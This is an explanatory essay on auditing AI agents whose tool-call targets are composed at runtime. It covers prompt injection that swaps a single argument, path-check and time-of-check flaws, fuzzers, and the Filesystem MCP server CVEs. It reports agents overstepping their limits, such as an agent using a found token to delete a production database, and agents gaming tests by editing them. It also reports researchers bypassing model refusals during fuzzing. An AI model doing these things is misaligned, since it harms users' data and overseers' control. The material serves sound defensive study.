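# Auditing AI agents whose tool calls and targets are built from text at runtime

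## What happens between an agent's text and the thing it touches?

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop with ordinary software, which can turn the model's text into actions such as opening a file, running a command or sending an email. The model itself only produces text, as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes, and the system around it executes the requests and holds the credentials. Engineers call this surrounding software the harness. A tool call is a piece of model output that names a tool and gives its arguments. Its target is the file, host, account, package or record that it acts on.

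An audit of an agent should establish which targets the agent can reach, which ones it did reach, and whether it should have reached them. Auditors of ordinary software can start by reading the program, but they learn much less from reading an agent's harness because it doesn't contain most of the target names. The model composes those names while it runs, using the user's request and whatever it has read so far. *AgentSight* (2025), which presents a monitoring tool for agents, describes the result as a kind of source code that is created only at runtime.

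Suppose a company runs an accounts agent with four tools: `list_files`, which lists a folder; `read_file(path)`; `run_shell(command)`, which passes a line of text to the operating system's command interpreter; and `send_email(to, attachment)`. A clerk types "Send Northwind its March invoice." The agent lists `/srv/accounts/clients`, then the `northwind` folder inside it, where it finds `2026-03-invoice.pdf` and a saved email. It reads the email, in which someone at Northwind asks for invoices to go to `billing@northwind.example`. Then it calls `send_email` with that address and the PDF's full path. Neither the address nor the path appeared in the clerk's request or in the harness's code.

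A conventional script for the same job would have the path and the address in its source, where a reviewer could see them before the first run. Many ordinary programs take names from outside, as a web server does when it opens a file named in a browser's request, but the rule that turns the input into a name is code that a reviewer can study. In the agent, that rule is in the model's learned parameters, and the same request may produce a different string on a later run.

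Paths and addresses are only two of the kinds of name that an agent writes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents, lists web browsing, shell execution, files, databases, mail, payments, cloud services and messages to other agents among the common tools. Even the tool names may come from elsewhere. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, each service describes the functions it offers and how a model may call them. The invoice job could easily involve six kinds of name:

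| Kind of name | In the invoice job | What turns the name into an object |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `send_email` | The harness's table of tools |
| Path | `/srv/accounts/clients/northwind/2026-03-invoice.pdf` | The operating system, folder by folder |
| Command | A line that extracts the text of the PDF | The shell, which splits the line and searches for the program |
| Web address | A link in the saved email to a supplier portal | A name lookup, then any redirects from the server |
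| Package name | A PDF library that the agent installs because a command is missing | The installer and the package registry |
| Recipient | `billing@northwind.example` | The mail system, with its forwarding rules and mailing lists |

### Five steps from text to effect

The chain begins when the model writes text. By then the harness has assembled everything the model sees: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the clerk's request, the folder listings and the saved email. The harness, and anyone who keeps its logs, can see all of this. The operating system sees nothing yet, and often no person does either. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced 917 model outputs through the code of 40 popular open-source agent systems. It found that 48% of the outputs could steer which operation ran next or could themselves run as code, and that 73% of those never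 reached a person. These figures describe where an output can flow, not how often it changes what happens in a given run.

Next the harness parses the text into a tool call. *Agentao* (2026), which describes one such harness, lists the call's parts: an identifier, the tool's name, the decoded arguments, the tool that the name refers to, and some metadata for permission checks. The harness now holds `to` and `attachment` as separate values that software can check against a rule. But the parsed call does not link the address to the saved email it came from, so a component that receives only the call cannot tell a copied address from an invented one.

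A check may run at the third step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six major harnesses and found three kinds of guardrail: path rules for the built-in file tools, pattern filters on the text of shell commands, and sandboxes, which limit what a command can reach once it runs. Many harnesses also ask the user. At this stage, a path rule, a filter or a clerk reading an approval prompt can check only the name as the model wrote it, and perhaps the conversation, but not the object itself. For example, the clerk can read `billing@northwind.example` on the screen without learning who receives mail there.

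A program can check a model call without testing the right thing. In Weng and colleagues' sample, programs checked something both before and after the model call at 82% of the places where they called a model, but only 5.3% of the places met every requirement of their task. The 5.3% figure depends partly on judgement, because language models derived the requirements and human reviewers corrected them. In one case, the failure is clear without that judgement. The program checked that a model's reply contained code, then ran the reply as code without checking whether anybody had approved running it.

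The fourth step is resolution, in which software turns the name into the actual object. For a path, the operating system goes folder by folder, and if `northwind` is a link, it continues wherever the link points. A mail server may forward the message to a third party. The approved text can stay the same but lead to a different object from the one the checker had in mind.

The text of a tool call can also change before it takes effect. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, counted five handovers between the model's shell call and the program's action: the harness packs the arguments, a wrapper passes them on, the shell parses them, the operating system hands them to the program, and the program parses them again. Any handover can strip a quotation mark, expand a symbol or cut off a long line. To observe these changes safely, the researchers replaced the program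 with a probe that reported what it received and executed nothing. Their main corpus held 47,828 shell calls from 261 working sessions on Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. It left other calls unchanged, so the share across all its calls is lower. Where it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. All ten harnesses the researchers measured altered at least one call.

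The last step is the effect: a read, a write, a new process, or data leaving the machine. The operating system's kernel handles every file and connection the tool opens, and a remote service can record its own end of a connection. The harness gets only what the tool returns, which for `send_email` might be the single word "sent", and the model gets only what the harness passes on. Zhong and colleagues describe a routine build command in a project with a malicious dependency. The build script reads the user's private login key and changes the shell's configuration, though the command and the approval prompt look innocuous. The group also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the harmful cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The collection shows that an agent's own account of its work is poor evidence of the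 effect. It can't be used to estimate how often agents do harm, because people file reports when something breaks.

### Whose permission the call uses

The operating system would open the wrong client's file because of ambient authority, which is permission a program has because of the account it runs under and uses just by naming an object. If the accounts agent runs under a service account that may read everything below `/srv/accounts/clients`, `read_file` works on every client's folder. The operating system checks the account against the file's permissions and doesn't consider that the clerk asked for Northwind's invoice. This practice is old and nearly universal, since programs on Unix and Windows ordinarily run with the authority of the user who starts them. An agent has the same kind of authority, but it builds the names of objects from text at runtime. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable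 Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agents that people install on their own machines, found that every stage of their processing has the user's full privileges, so no internal barrier contains a fault in one stage.

Tokens for online services work the same way. In 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company that serves car-rental firms. According to the founder's account in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume in one call. The company had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave authority over the hosting provider's whole interface. The backups were on the deleted volume. Financial Express says the founder later confirmed that the data had been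 recovered, while Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* says some months of it could not be fully recovered.

One remedy is to replace standing permission with capabilities, unforgeable references that each identify one object and carry the right to use it. Another is to keep referring to objects by name and check each access. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) described the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, handle every access, and be small enough that people can be sure their analysis and tests of it are complete. Anderson found that a commercial operating system of the day failed these requirements because it suspended its memory checks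 while its supervisor program worked on a user's behalf, and because the supervisor, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to verify.

The demands fit agents well. A prompt instruction never to open other clients' folders meets none of them, because the model that reads the instruction is also the one being restrained. Path rules in the harness are better, but they govern only the built-in tools. In 77 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the shell was a way around them, because a rule on `read_file` does not apply to a shell command that prints the same file.

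Anderson's monitor checks a reference only against the rights of the user the program runs for, which is not enough for agents. The clerk may read any client's invoice and email anyone, so even a perfect monitor enforcing those rights would let Northwind's invoice go to a stranger. An agent's policy (the explicit rules by which a monitor allows a call, denies it or refers it to a person) therefore has to be narrower than the user's rights and closer to the task in hand. Much of the difficulty in auditing agents comes from having to write such rules for arguments that nobody has seen yet.

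### How a call comes to have the wrong target

The most common cause is an honest mistake. For example, the agent may find a draft and a final invoice for March and attach the draft. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between picking the wrong tool, picking the right tool but giving it arguments that have no basis in the request or the context, and guessing what an ambiguous request means when the agent should have asked. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell interprets an unquoted tilde as shorthand for that directory.

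The second cause is prompt injection, in which the agent reads content that contains instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) describes the underlying failure as "tool-returned content is treated as trusted instruction". The saved email in Northwind's folder is such content. Injected instructions can look routine. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark, builds attacks that keep the form of the agent's next legitimate call but change one key argument, such as an amount, a date or the recipient. In the invoice job, the agent would use the right tool to send the right PDF to the wrong address. A rule that only checks whether the agent may send email would allow this.

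A model may also pursue something that neither the user nor an attacker asked for. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to delete only the files it had created but deleted all of the project's code, and others that were supposed to fix the program but changed the tests. The PocketOS deletion is partly a case of this, since no one had requested a deletion. It was also partly an honest mistake. When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The model produced that explanation after the event, in answer to an accusing question, so it may not describe what led to the call.

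The model contributed to the problem in 168 of the 290 reports. Zhong and colleagues classify 130 of these as wrong actions, 56 as failures to follow instructions and 21 as prompt injection, with some overlap. The categories describe behaviour, so a "wrong goal" (76 reports) may mean that the agent misread the request or that it pursued something else, and it is seldom clear from the reports which. It is even less clear from a single tool call, because `send_email` with a wrong address looks the same whatever the cause. The causes still need different fixes. An agent that guesses addresses can learn to ask for them, but this does not help when an attacker supplies a confident and specific address.

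### Checking during a run and reconstructing it afterwards

Auditing covers two activities that use different evidence. A check during the run happens before the action takes effect, so it can use only the name, the policy and the conversation so far. Wrongly allowing the action can lose the invoice, while wrongly blocking it keeps the clerk waiting needlessly. An investigator who reconstructs the run later has more time and can examine effects as well as names, if someone recorded them.

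An agent's activity is usually recorded in two separate logs that are not linked. *AgentLoupe* (2026), which proposes a tracing system inside the operating system's kernel, describes what each one misses. Application-level tools record prompts, responses and the tool calls that the framework declares, but miss whatever the framework does not expose. System-level tools record system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, but can trace them back only as far as the agent's process, so a session of many model replies appears as one actor. Suppose the accounts agent runs a shell command and a file in another client's folder is opened during the same minute. The command is in the first log and the file access is in the second, and an investigator must still show that one led to the other. Stable identifiers, like those *Agentao* assigns to each call, help inside the harness by connecting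 the permission decision with the tool's output and later replay records.

Judging failures from the conversation log alone can put the blame in the wrong place. When Yang and colleagues applied such a method to their production sessions, it attributed 95.1% of the failures to the model, although the handovers between the model's text and the program had caused more than half of them.

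## How much can be found out before the agent is deployed?

An auditor can look for wrong targets before deployment using static or dynamic analysis. Static analysis examines the agent's code and configuration without running them. Dynamic analysis runs the system, usually on test requests, and observes what it does. Static analysis can cover every possible run at once, but a single line of an agent's harness causes problems for it.

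### The line that can call anything

A call graph shows which functions in a program may call which others. Security tools trace paths through it to find out, for example, whether text from a web form can reach a database command. The graph is sound if it includes every call that could happen in any run, and precise if it includes few calls that could never happen. Analysts usually have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

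In a conventional invoice script, the function that prepares the message names the function it calls to open the PDF, so an analyser can link the two. The accounts agent's harness instead has one generic line, `call(tool_name, arguments)`, and the model supplies both values. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same construction in a popular open-source agent. One line looks up the tool named in the model's reply, and a later line runs that tool on text from the same reply. One of the agent's search tools passed part of this text to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. When the researchers traced the calls backwards from `eval`, they could get no further than the search tool, because nothing in the code calls that tool by name. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

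A sound analysis has to draw an arrow from the generic line to every tool, with every possible argument. For illustration, suppose the agent's service account can read 400 client folders with 50 files in each. The Northwind job needs only two files, the saved email and the March PDF, but the analyser must list all 20,000 because the path is a parameter and nothing in the code narrows it. `send_email` accepts any address, so the analyser must also list every file as possibly going to anyone, and `run_shell` adds whatever else the account is allowed to do on the machine. The list is correct, but it would be the same for an agent that has never misdirected a file and one that does so daily.

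A precise analysis that draws arrows only for names written in the source has the opposite fault: it misses tools and files whose names are built at runtime. It finds no tool calls or file reads, so it gives a clean result even for an agent that regularly emails invoices.

Tool names are easier to determine before deployment than targets. The harness lists its four tools in a table, so an analyser that understands the table can identify exactly which tools the agent can call, until someone connects an outside service that brings its own. No such table exists for paths, addresses or commands.

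Real analysers can both miss flaws and raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues ran a static tool, LLMSmith, on 20 open-source agents to look for places where a user's text could reach a dangerous operation. It found 10 real flaws, raised 332 false alarms and missed 25 known flaws. It missed nine because of indirect calls like the generic line, and the other 16 because its list of dangerous functions had only three entries. Many false alarms arose because LLMSmith matched function names as strings and so drew arrows for calls that don't exist. Others concerned arguments that no user could influence or that the program had already restricted.

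### Reflection and eval

Programmers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Many languages offer reflection, which lets a program look up a class or function by a name held in a string. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness*, give a small Java example in which a program stores the word "Target" in a variable, looks up the class with that name, and calls one of its methods. OPAL, a widely used analyser, resolves such a lookup only when the name is a constant at that point. Because the name here is in a variable, OPAL leaves the call out of its call graph without warning the user.

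The group compared the static call graphs of three Java analysers with what the programs did when they ran, and found 1,459 calls that had happened but were missing from the graphs. Reflection was only one of the causes. They then added warnings at the places in the analysers where calls get lost, and these flagged between 74% and 92% of the gaps in programs held back for testing. A similar warning at an agent's generic line would be easy to add and accurate, but it would only mark where the analysis stops. The auditor would still not know what the agent could do after that point.

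`eval` is harder to analyse than reflection. Reflection selects something that already exists in the program, so an analyser can at least list the candidates. The text given to `eval` is a program and can do anything the language allows. An agent's tool name can be analysed like reflection, by listing the available tools, but a command for `run_shell` poses the same problem as `eval`. Of the 917 model outputs that Weng and colleagues traced, 66 ran as code, in nine of the 40 systems.

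One way to find the names is to run the program. In 2011 Bodden and colleagues published TamiFlex, which runs a Java program, records which classes and methods its reflective calls reach, and passes the record to a static analyser, which can then treat those calls like ordinary ones. Rafieian and colleagues still suggest TamiFlex to users whose analyser cannot resolve a reflective call.

A recording covers only the recorded runs. This may be enough for a Java program, since its set of classes changes mainly when programmers release a new version, and a good set of tests may load most of them. But the names the accounts agent uses change with its work. A recording made throughout March contains no path ending in `2026-04-invoice.pdf`, so it is out of date by the first invoice of April. The auditor could replace the exact names with a pattern that covers any client and any month, but this pattern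 would also allow the wrong client's invoice. The recording also can't show what the agent would do after reading a malicious email that nobody has sent yet.

### What static analysis does deliver

Static analysis of agents works best on questions whose answers don't depend on the values passed to a tool. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University (2026) ask what kinds of effect a tool's code can have. They built an analyser that searches the code for library functions that write files or open network connections, then produces a short summary called a synopsis. For a file-writing tool, the synopsis lists that the `path` argument can lead to a file write, and that the `content` argument can lead to both a file write and a network write. The tool's description mentioned only the file write. The network write came from hidden usage reporting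 that the researchers had added to the code, modelled on a real leak. An agent working on confidential code could use the synopsis to refuse this tool before calling it.

The synopsis can't establish whether a write will stay inside the project folder, because the path is not built until runtime. An agent that relied on the synopsis alone would have to refuse every write. Adam and colleagues therefore ask tool developers to wrap each file or network operation in its own small sandbox, which receives the limits for that call and checks the actual path against them. A second static pass verifies that the developers wrapped every such operation and that no code changes the limits before they reach the sandbox. This division of work is sensible for agents because static analysis can confirm before deployment that the checks are in place, even though the checks themselves can't run until the path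 is known.

To test the design, the group recorded three software-development sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version, and replayed them under four kinds of protection:

| Protection | Harmless sessions allowed | Harmful sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Synopses alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Synopses with a sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

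Six sessions chosen by the designers show that the mechanism can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it would fail in use. The designers also assumed a correct policy for every request, and getting one is a large part of the difficulty. The prototype analyses tools written in Rust, whose strict rules help the analyser, but many tools are written in Python or JavaScript. Its analysis also stops where a tool hands over to a shell, a database or a web service, so a synopsis of the accounts agent's `run_shell` could include little more than the fact that it runs commands. When a tool runs on somebody else's server, the client also needs proof that the server is running the code that the analyser examined.

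*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for known kinds of mistake. It treats tool parameters and model replies as untrusted, and traces them through the code to operations such as calling `eval`, starting a process or querying a database. It also checks the configuration files that connect an agent to MCP services for overly broad file access, missing sandboxes and unverified servers, and it searches for exposed passwords and access tokens. On 22 samples with 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 of the flaws, with no false alarms.

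The team built this benchmark itself, and 22 of the 42 flaws were configuration mistakes or exposed credentials, which a scanner can find without knowing any runtime argument. The scanner follows data only within a single function, so it can lose track of text that one function passes to another. For the accounts agent, the configuration check would probably be the most useful part. A setting that opens all 400 client folders is visible before the model writes anything, and narrowing it reduces the number of possible targets regardless of what the model writes later. Such a scan also looks for things like a token left in an unrelated file, as in the PocketOS deletion.

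How well a scanner works also depends on the programming language. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a trial on nine deliberately flawed MCP servers. The static analyser flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it could not parse the JavaScript code properly. Running the servers in a sandbox exposed flaws in all nine.

A scan before deployment can also show where a later audit will lack evidence. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a company agent whose email tool writes no structured log, whose customer-record query has no step for human approval, and whose add-on has no fixed version. None of these gaps proves that anything will go wrong. But if the accounts agent's `send_email` tool had no log, nobody could later establish who received the invoice. Adding the log before the first run takes little work.

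The code can also often show whether an agent's loop has a limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a static analyzer that looks for loops in which an agent may call models or tools indefinitely. To trace calls through the generic dispatch line, the analyzer models how eight common agent frameworks register their tools and adds the missing links from the dispatcher to each tool. In one program it found, the loop continued for as long as the model's output kept including another web search request. The team scanned 6,549 repositories and confirmed 68 of the analyzer's 74 reports by hand, in 47 projects. This is far better than LLMSmith's record, partly because a loop without a limit is a fault whatever search terms the model writes. The figures don't show how many such loops the analyzer missed.

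Static analysis can also list the places where a model's text becomes an action. Weng and colleagues began with parsers that picked out 1,226 places in 40 systems where the code might call a model. Language-model agents inspected each one and human reviewers checked their work, which left 496 real call sites. That is about a dozen per system, few enough for an auditor to read closely. The group then split each reply into its separate outputs and labelled them by what the program had asked for and what it did with the answer. Of the 917 outputs, 502 were free text, and 35% of the free-text outputs could steer the program or run as code. In 28 of the 40 systems, the code for at least one call site did not properly check that the action the model proposed was among those it had been offered. That check takes little work because it needs only the table of tools.

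The inventory overstates the danger, as a sound analysis tends to. Weng and colleagues found 1,697 places where a check was missing or too weak, and after screening them by hand they dismissed 1,407 as harmless for security. In 114 of the remaining 290, the missing check would have stopped or narrowed an attack. These 114 amounted to 60 distinct faults, and the researchers reproduced 38 of them by running the systems. Narrowing the list this far took a great deal of manual work. Small patches stopped the original attack in all 38 cases.

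### Testing with a map

The graph of tools can guide such tests even when it is too broad to be conclusive. In *AgentRaft*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first tool's output could be the second's input, as with `read_file` and `send_email`. They describe the graph as an over-approximation, meaning that it should include everything that might happen, along with some things that won't. But a language model helps prune the graph, so it may also lack some real connections. Their system then writes a request for each chain of tools, runs the agent on it, and follows the data.

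The tests look for over-exposed data, which Lin and colleagues define as data the agent retrieved and sent even though the user did not mean to send it and the receiving tool did not strictly require it. In a case from a real agent, the user asked it to email the date and amount of a payment, and it also sent the card number and security code. The group built its tests from 6,675 published tools and found over-exposure in 57% of the possible chains. The requests were designed to drive the agent into those chains, so 57% is not the rate in everyday use. The figure also depends on a panel of language models that voted on which data was necessary. Requests guided by the graph uncovered 69% of the problems within 50 attempts, whereas random requests had uncovered only about 20% after 300.

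A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for failures. A directed fuzzer tries to reach one place in the code, usually a dangerous operation. It prioritizes inputs whose runs came close to that place, measured in steps through the program, then alters them and tries again. Ordinary fuzzers alter bits and bytes, which is of little use when the input is a request in English. Liu and colleagues presented AgentFuzz, a directed fuzzer for agents, at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

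AgentFuzz begins at a dangerous operation and traces its callers backwards as far as the call graph goes. It gives the names of the functions on this trail to a language model, which writes a request that should lead the agent to use them. If the trail contains a function named `calculator`, for example, the request will be about arithmetic. AgentFuzz runs the agent on the request, records which functions ran, and scores the attempt:

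score = 0.5 × meaning + 0.5 × closeness − penalty

"Meaning" is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the purpose of the target. "Closeness" is 1 divided by the number of steps still to go. The penalty increases each time AgentFuzz selects the same request or trail, which keeps it from getting stuck. With these weights, a run that stops one step short of the target earns 0.5 for closeness, while a good match in meaning can earn 5. Distance plays a small part because, if the graph has no arrow from the generic line to the right tool, the distance is infinite and the closeness is zero for every attempt that stops there. When Liu and colleagues switched off the rating for meaning, AgentFuzz found 27 flaws instead of 34.

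The fuzzer then either rewords the most promising request so that the model picks a different tool, or changes the data in the request so that the argument meets a condition in the tool's code. To make the second kind of change, it uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values to satisfy a set of conditions, to work out what the argument must contain. An attempt counts as a success only if a harmless marker reaches the dangerous operation, which is why AgentFuzz raised no false alarms.

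Liu and colleagues used AgentFuzz to test 20 popular open-source agents that offer a web service, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agents contained 828 dangerous operations, and each operation was tested for five minutes. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents, and the researchers confirmed by hand that an attacker could exploit every one. The flaws account for 23 entries in the public CVE register of vulnerabilities according to the paper's abstract, but 27 according to a later passage. The tests took 69 hours of processor time in total, so a developer could repeat them before each release.

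In 14 of the 34 cases, a harmful request worked only after the researchers bypassed the model's refusal or the developers' written instructions to it. Some developers had evidently relied on the prompt when a check in the code would have worked. The paper recommends conventional repairs: replacing `eval` with a function that can only do arithmetic, isolating code that must run, and restricting what can reach it.

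Other groups have aimed fuzzers at different failures. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a fuzzer that tries to make agents use up their resources. It found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) mentions ChainFuzzer, which looks for unsafe data flows across several tools.

### What a clean test is worth

AgentFuzz found no flaw in most of the 828 operations. Liu and colleagues picked 83 of these at random and read the code. A user could not influence 78 of them, strict input checks protected four, and one had a real flaw. AgentFuzz missed it because it sends only single requests, and the agent stored the harmful text in one exchange and ran it in a later one. If the sample is typical, about ten flaws remain among the roughly 800 operations where AgentFuzz found nothing, though one flaw is too few for a firm estimate. Liu and colleagues also report a recall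 of 97% for AgentFuzz, but they measured it against 35 known flaws, 34 of which AgentFuzz had found itself.

These tests also look for faults in which text reaches an operation that should never have received it. But in the accounts agent's worst mistakes, such as when `read_file` opens another client's invoice or `send_email` sends to a stranger, each tool works exactly as its developer intended. To catch these mistakes, a fuzzer would need a record of which file and which address were right for the request, and for most requests nobody has written that down. Testing works better on the fixed parts of the system. For example, testers can compare how a command checker parses a line with how the shell parses it, or prove that a written policy never allows a certain call.

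Even a large number of tests can miss an error rate that matters in use. Suppose the accounts agent handles 1,000 test invoices without attaching a wrong file. An agent that errs in 0.3% of cases would pass that test about one time in twenty, so the auditor can't confidently rule out that rate. At 200 invoices a day, it would mean a wrong attachment roughly every other day. The calculation also assumes that the test requests are independent of each other and resemble real ones. But attackers deliberately write emails that differ from the test requests, and next month's clients will have folder names that no test contained.

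A clean result may also be due more to the model than to the system around it. Of the 60 faults that Weng and colleagues tried to trigger, 22 never occurred. In 15 of these, the model or its provider's safety filter blocked the harmful value, but the code that would have received it was still vulnerable. In one system, the model detected the planted instruction in all ten attempts. Another model might miss it, and the company could switch models without changing the harness.

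## Why is checking the text of a file path not enough?

The model writes the path to Northwind's invoice during the run, so the harness has to check it then. The simplest check compares text. Suppose the company allows the accounts agent to use the folder `/srv/accounts/clients`, and the harness accepts any path that begins with that text. It accepts `/srv/accounts/clients/northwind/2026-03-invoice.pdf` and refuses anything under `/srv/accounts/payroll`. But it also accepts `/srv/accounts/clients-archive/northwind/2019-03-invoice.pdf`, even though `clients-archive` is a separate folder beside `clients` and nobody meant to give the agent access to it.

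Programmers can fix this mistake by comparing whole components, the names between the slashes, so that `clients` and `clients-archive` count as different. But the check still covers only the text the model wrote. When the operating system follows a path, what it finds depends on the state of the folders at that moment.

### From a path to a file

Linux resolves a path in steps, as the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* describes. If the path begins with a slash, Linux starts at the root directory of the process that made the request. Otherwise it starts at the process's current directory, which the process inherits from the program that launched it and can change at any time. The relative path `northwind/2026-03-invoice.pdf` therefore leads to the invoice only if the tool's current directory is `clients`. If the harness has a different current directory, it may check one file while the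 tool opens another. Even a path that begins with a slash can lead two processes to different files, because a process may have its own root directory or its own arrangement of file systems, as in a container.

Linux then takes the components one at a time. It looks up `srv` in the root directory, `accounts` in `srv`, and so on, checking that the process has permission to search each folder. The component `..` means the parent folder. The path `/srv/accounts/clients/../payroll/march.pdf` begins like the path of a file in `clients`, but Linux goes from `clients` back to `accounts` and opens a payroll file.

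A harness that simplifies a path before checking it, by deleting each `..` and the name before it, can check the wrong path if one of those names is a symbolic link, a small file that contains another path. Suppose `northwind` is a link to `/srv/shared/northwind`, and the agent asks for `/srv/accounts/clients/northwind/../prices.pdf`. The harness would check `/srv/accounts/clients/prices.pdf`, but Linux follows the link before it goes up a level, so it opens `/srv/shared/prices.pdf`.

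A link can lead to a folder that contains further links, and Linux follows up to 40 links when resolving one path. If the last component is a link, some system calls act on the link itself and others on the file it points to, so two tools can receive the same path and act on different objects.

Hard links are harder to spot than symbolic links. A Unix file can have several names in different folders of the same file system, and none of them is the original. If somebody gives a payroll file a second name in Northwind's folder, that name resolves to a path inside the permitted folder, with no symbolic link involved. The system stores a count of each file's names, so a harness can refuse any file that has more than one, although it can't use the count to find the other names.

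Mounts can also change what a path refers to without changing its text. When an administrator mounts a network drive at a folder, the folder's path refers to the top of the drive instead of whatever was there before. In *Pathname lookup*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, Brown warns that resolving a path involves many rules and special cases. A harness that imitates this process with string operations has to get all of them right.

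### Two flaws in the Filesystem MCP server

The developers of the Filesystem MCP server, a widely copied program, made two of these mistakes. The server is one of the reference implementations that accompany the Model Context Protocol. It gives an agent tools to read, write and list files, and the person who installs it chooses which directories the agent may use. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report from the security company Cymulate, explains how both of the server's path checks failed.

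The first flaw, CVE-2025-53110, was the prefix comparison from the invoice example. The server accepted any path that began with the name of a permitted directory, so an agent could also list, read and write in neighbouring directories whose names began with that name.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, concerned symbolic links. The server did resolve each link and compare the real location with the permitted directories. When the target lay outside them, the code correctly raised an error. But the error handler was written as if the error meant that the file didn't exist yet, which is normal when an agent creates a new one. It therefore checked the folder that held the link and, because that folder was permitted, allowed the request. Beber showed that this gave access to any file the server's account could reach, and that writing such files could lead to running code.

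GitHub rated the severity of each flaw as high, at 7.3 out of 10. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) and *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025), which reproduce GitHub's advisories in a public vulnerability database, recommend upgrading the server to version 2025.7.1. Under the older numbering, the advisories list versions before 0.6.3 as affected, while NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025), the US government's entry, puts the fix for the link flaw at 0.6.4. Version 2025.7.1 is fixed according to both sources, so it is the safe minimum. Beber reported the flaws on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released the patch on 1 July.

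The link flaw is the more instructive of the two because the developers had understood the problem and written the correct check, but one wrong assumption in the error handling made it ineffective. A path checker should reject a path whenever resolution fails for an unrecognised reason, and handle new files as a separate case. A single test with a link to an outside file would have exposed the flaw.

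Beber also noticed that Claude, the model in the trial, used the directory before comparing it with the server's list of permitted directories and remarking that the mismatch might be a security vulnerability.

### The time between the check and the use

Suppose the harness resolves the path correctly, finds that it leads to Northwind's March invoice, and passes the same text to `send_email`, which resolves it again. If a colleague has replaced the PDF in the meantime, or an attacker has put a link in its place, the tool attaches a file that the harness never checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw.

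An ordinary program may open a file a fraction of a millisecond after checking it, while an agent's harness may wait several minutes in between for the clerk to answer an approval prompt. Details can also change between tool calls. The agent reads the saved email, the model takes a few seconds to write its next step, and the agent then sends the invoice to an address that somebody may have corrected in the meantime.

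Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the time between tool calls. To build their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, they started from 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, chat, travel and office tools, and kept the 66 that involved at least two calls and were not prompt-injection tests. They read the correct sequence of calls for each task and judged that 56 of the 66 contained a possible flaw, in which an early call read something and a later call relied on it not having changed. These labels mark where a change could do harm, but they don't measure how often such changes happen.

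The pair then tried three defences on an agent that ran on GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor watched for risky pairs of tool calls, which a language model had picked out from the tools' descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% of those that the agent produced itself.
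- Fusing two tools into one operation, so that the model no longer had to write anything between them, cut the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds in the chat environment.

With all three defences together, the share of executed runs that contained a flaw fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight of the 66 tasks to about five. That difference is too small to support much of a conclusion about the defences. The 12% is also puzzling, since Lilienthal and Hong had judged 55 of the agent's 66 plans to be vulnerable. A monitor that detects 14% of those 55 would find about eight, so the 12% may count only flagged runs. If so, both percentages leave out most of the vulnerable runs. The shorter gap is a clearer gain, although 0.07 seconds is still ample time for another program to replace a file.

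Researchers have published little else on the subject. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and placed only two in this category. The other paper examined ten open-source browser agents and many real websites, and found the flaw common because a page can change after the agent has planned its click. Rashidi argues that MCP tools have the same weakness because a client checks a tool's description when it first discovers the tool, then trusts that description on every later call.

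The survey also mentions a related fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an unfamiliar project before the user had said whether to trust it. Because the code could run before the check was complete, it didn't have to exploit a change made after the check.

### Repairs

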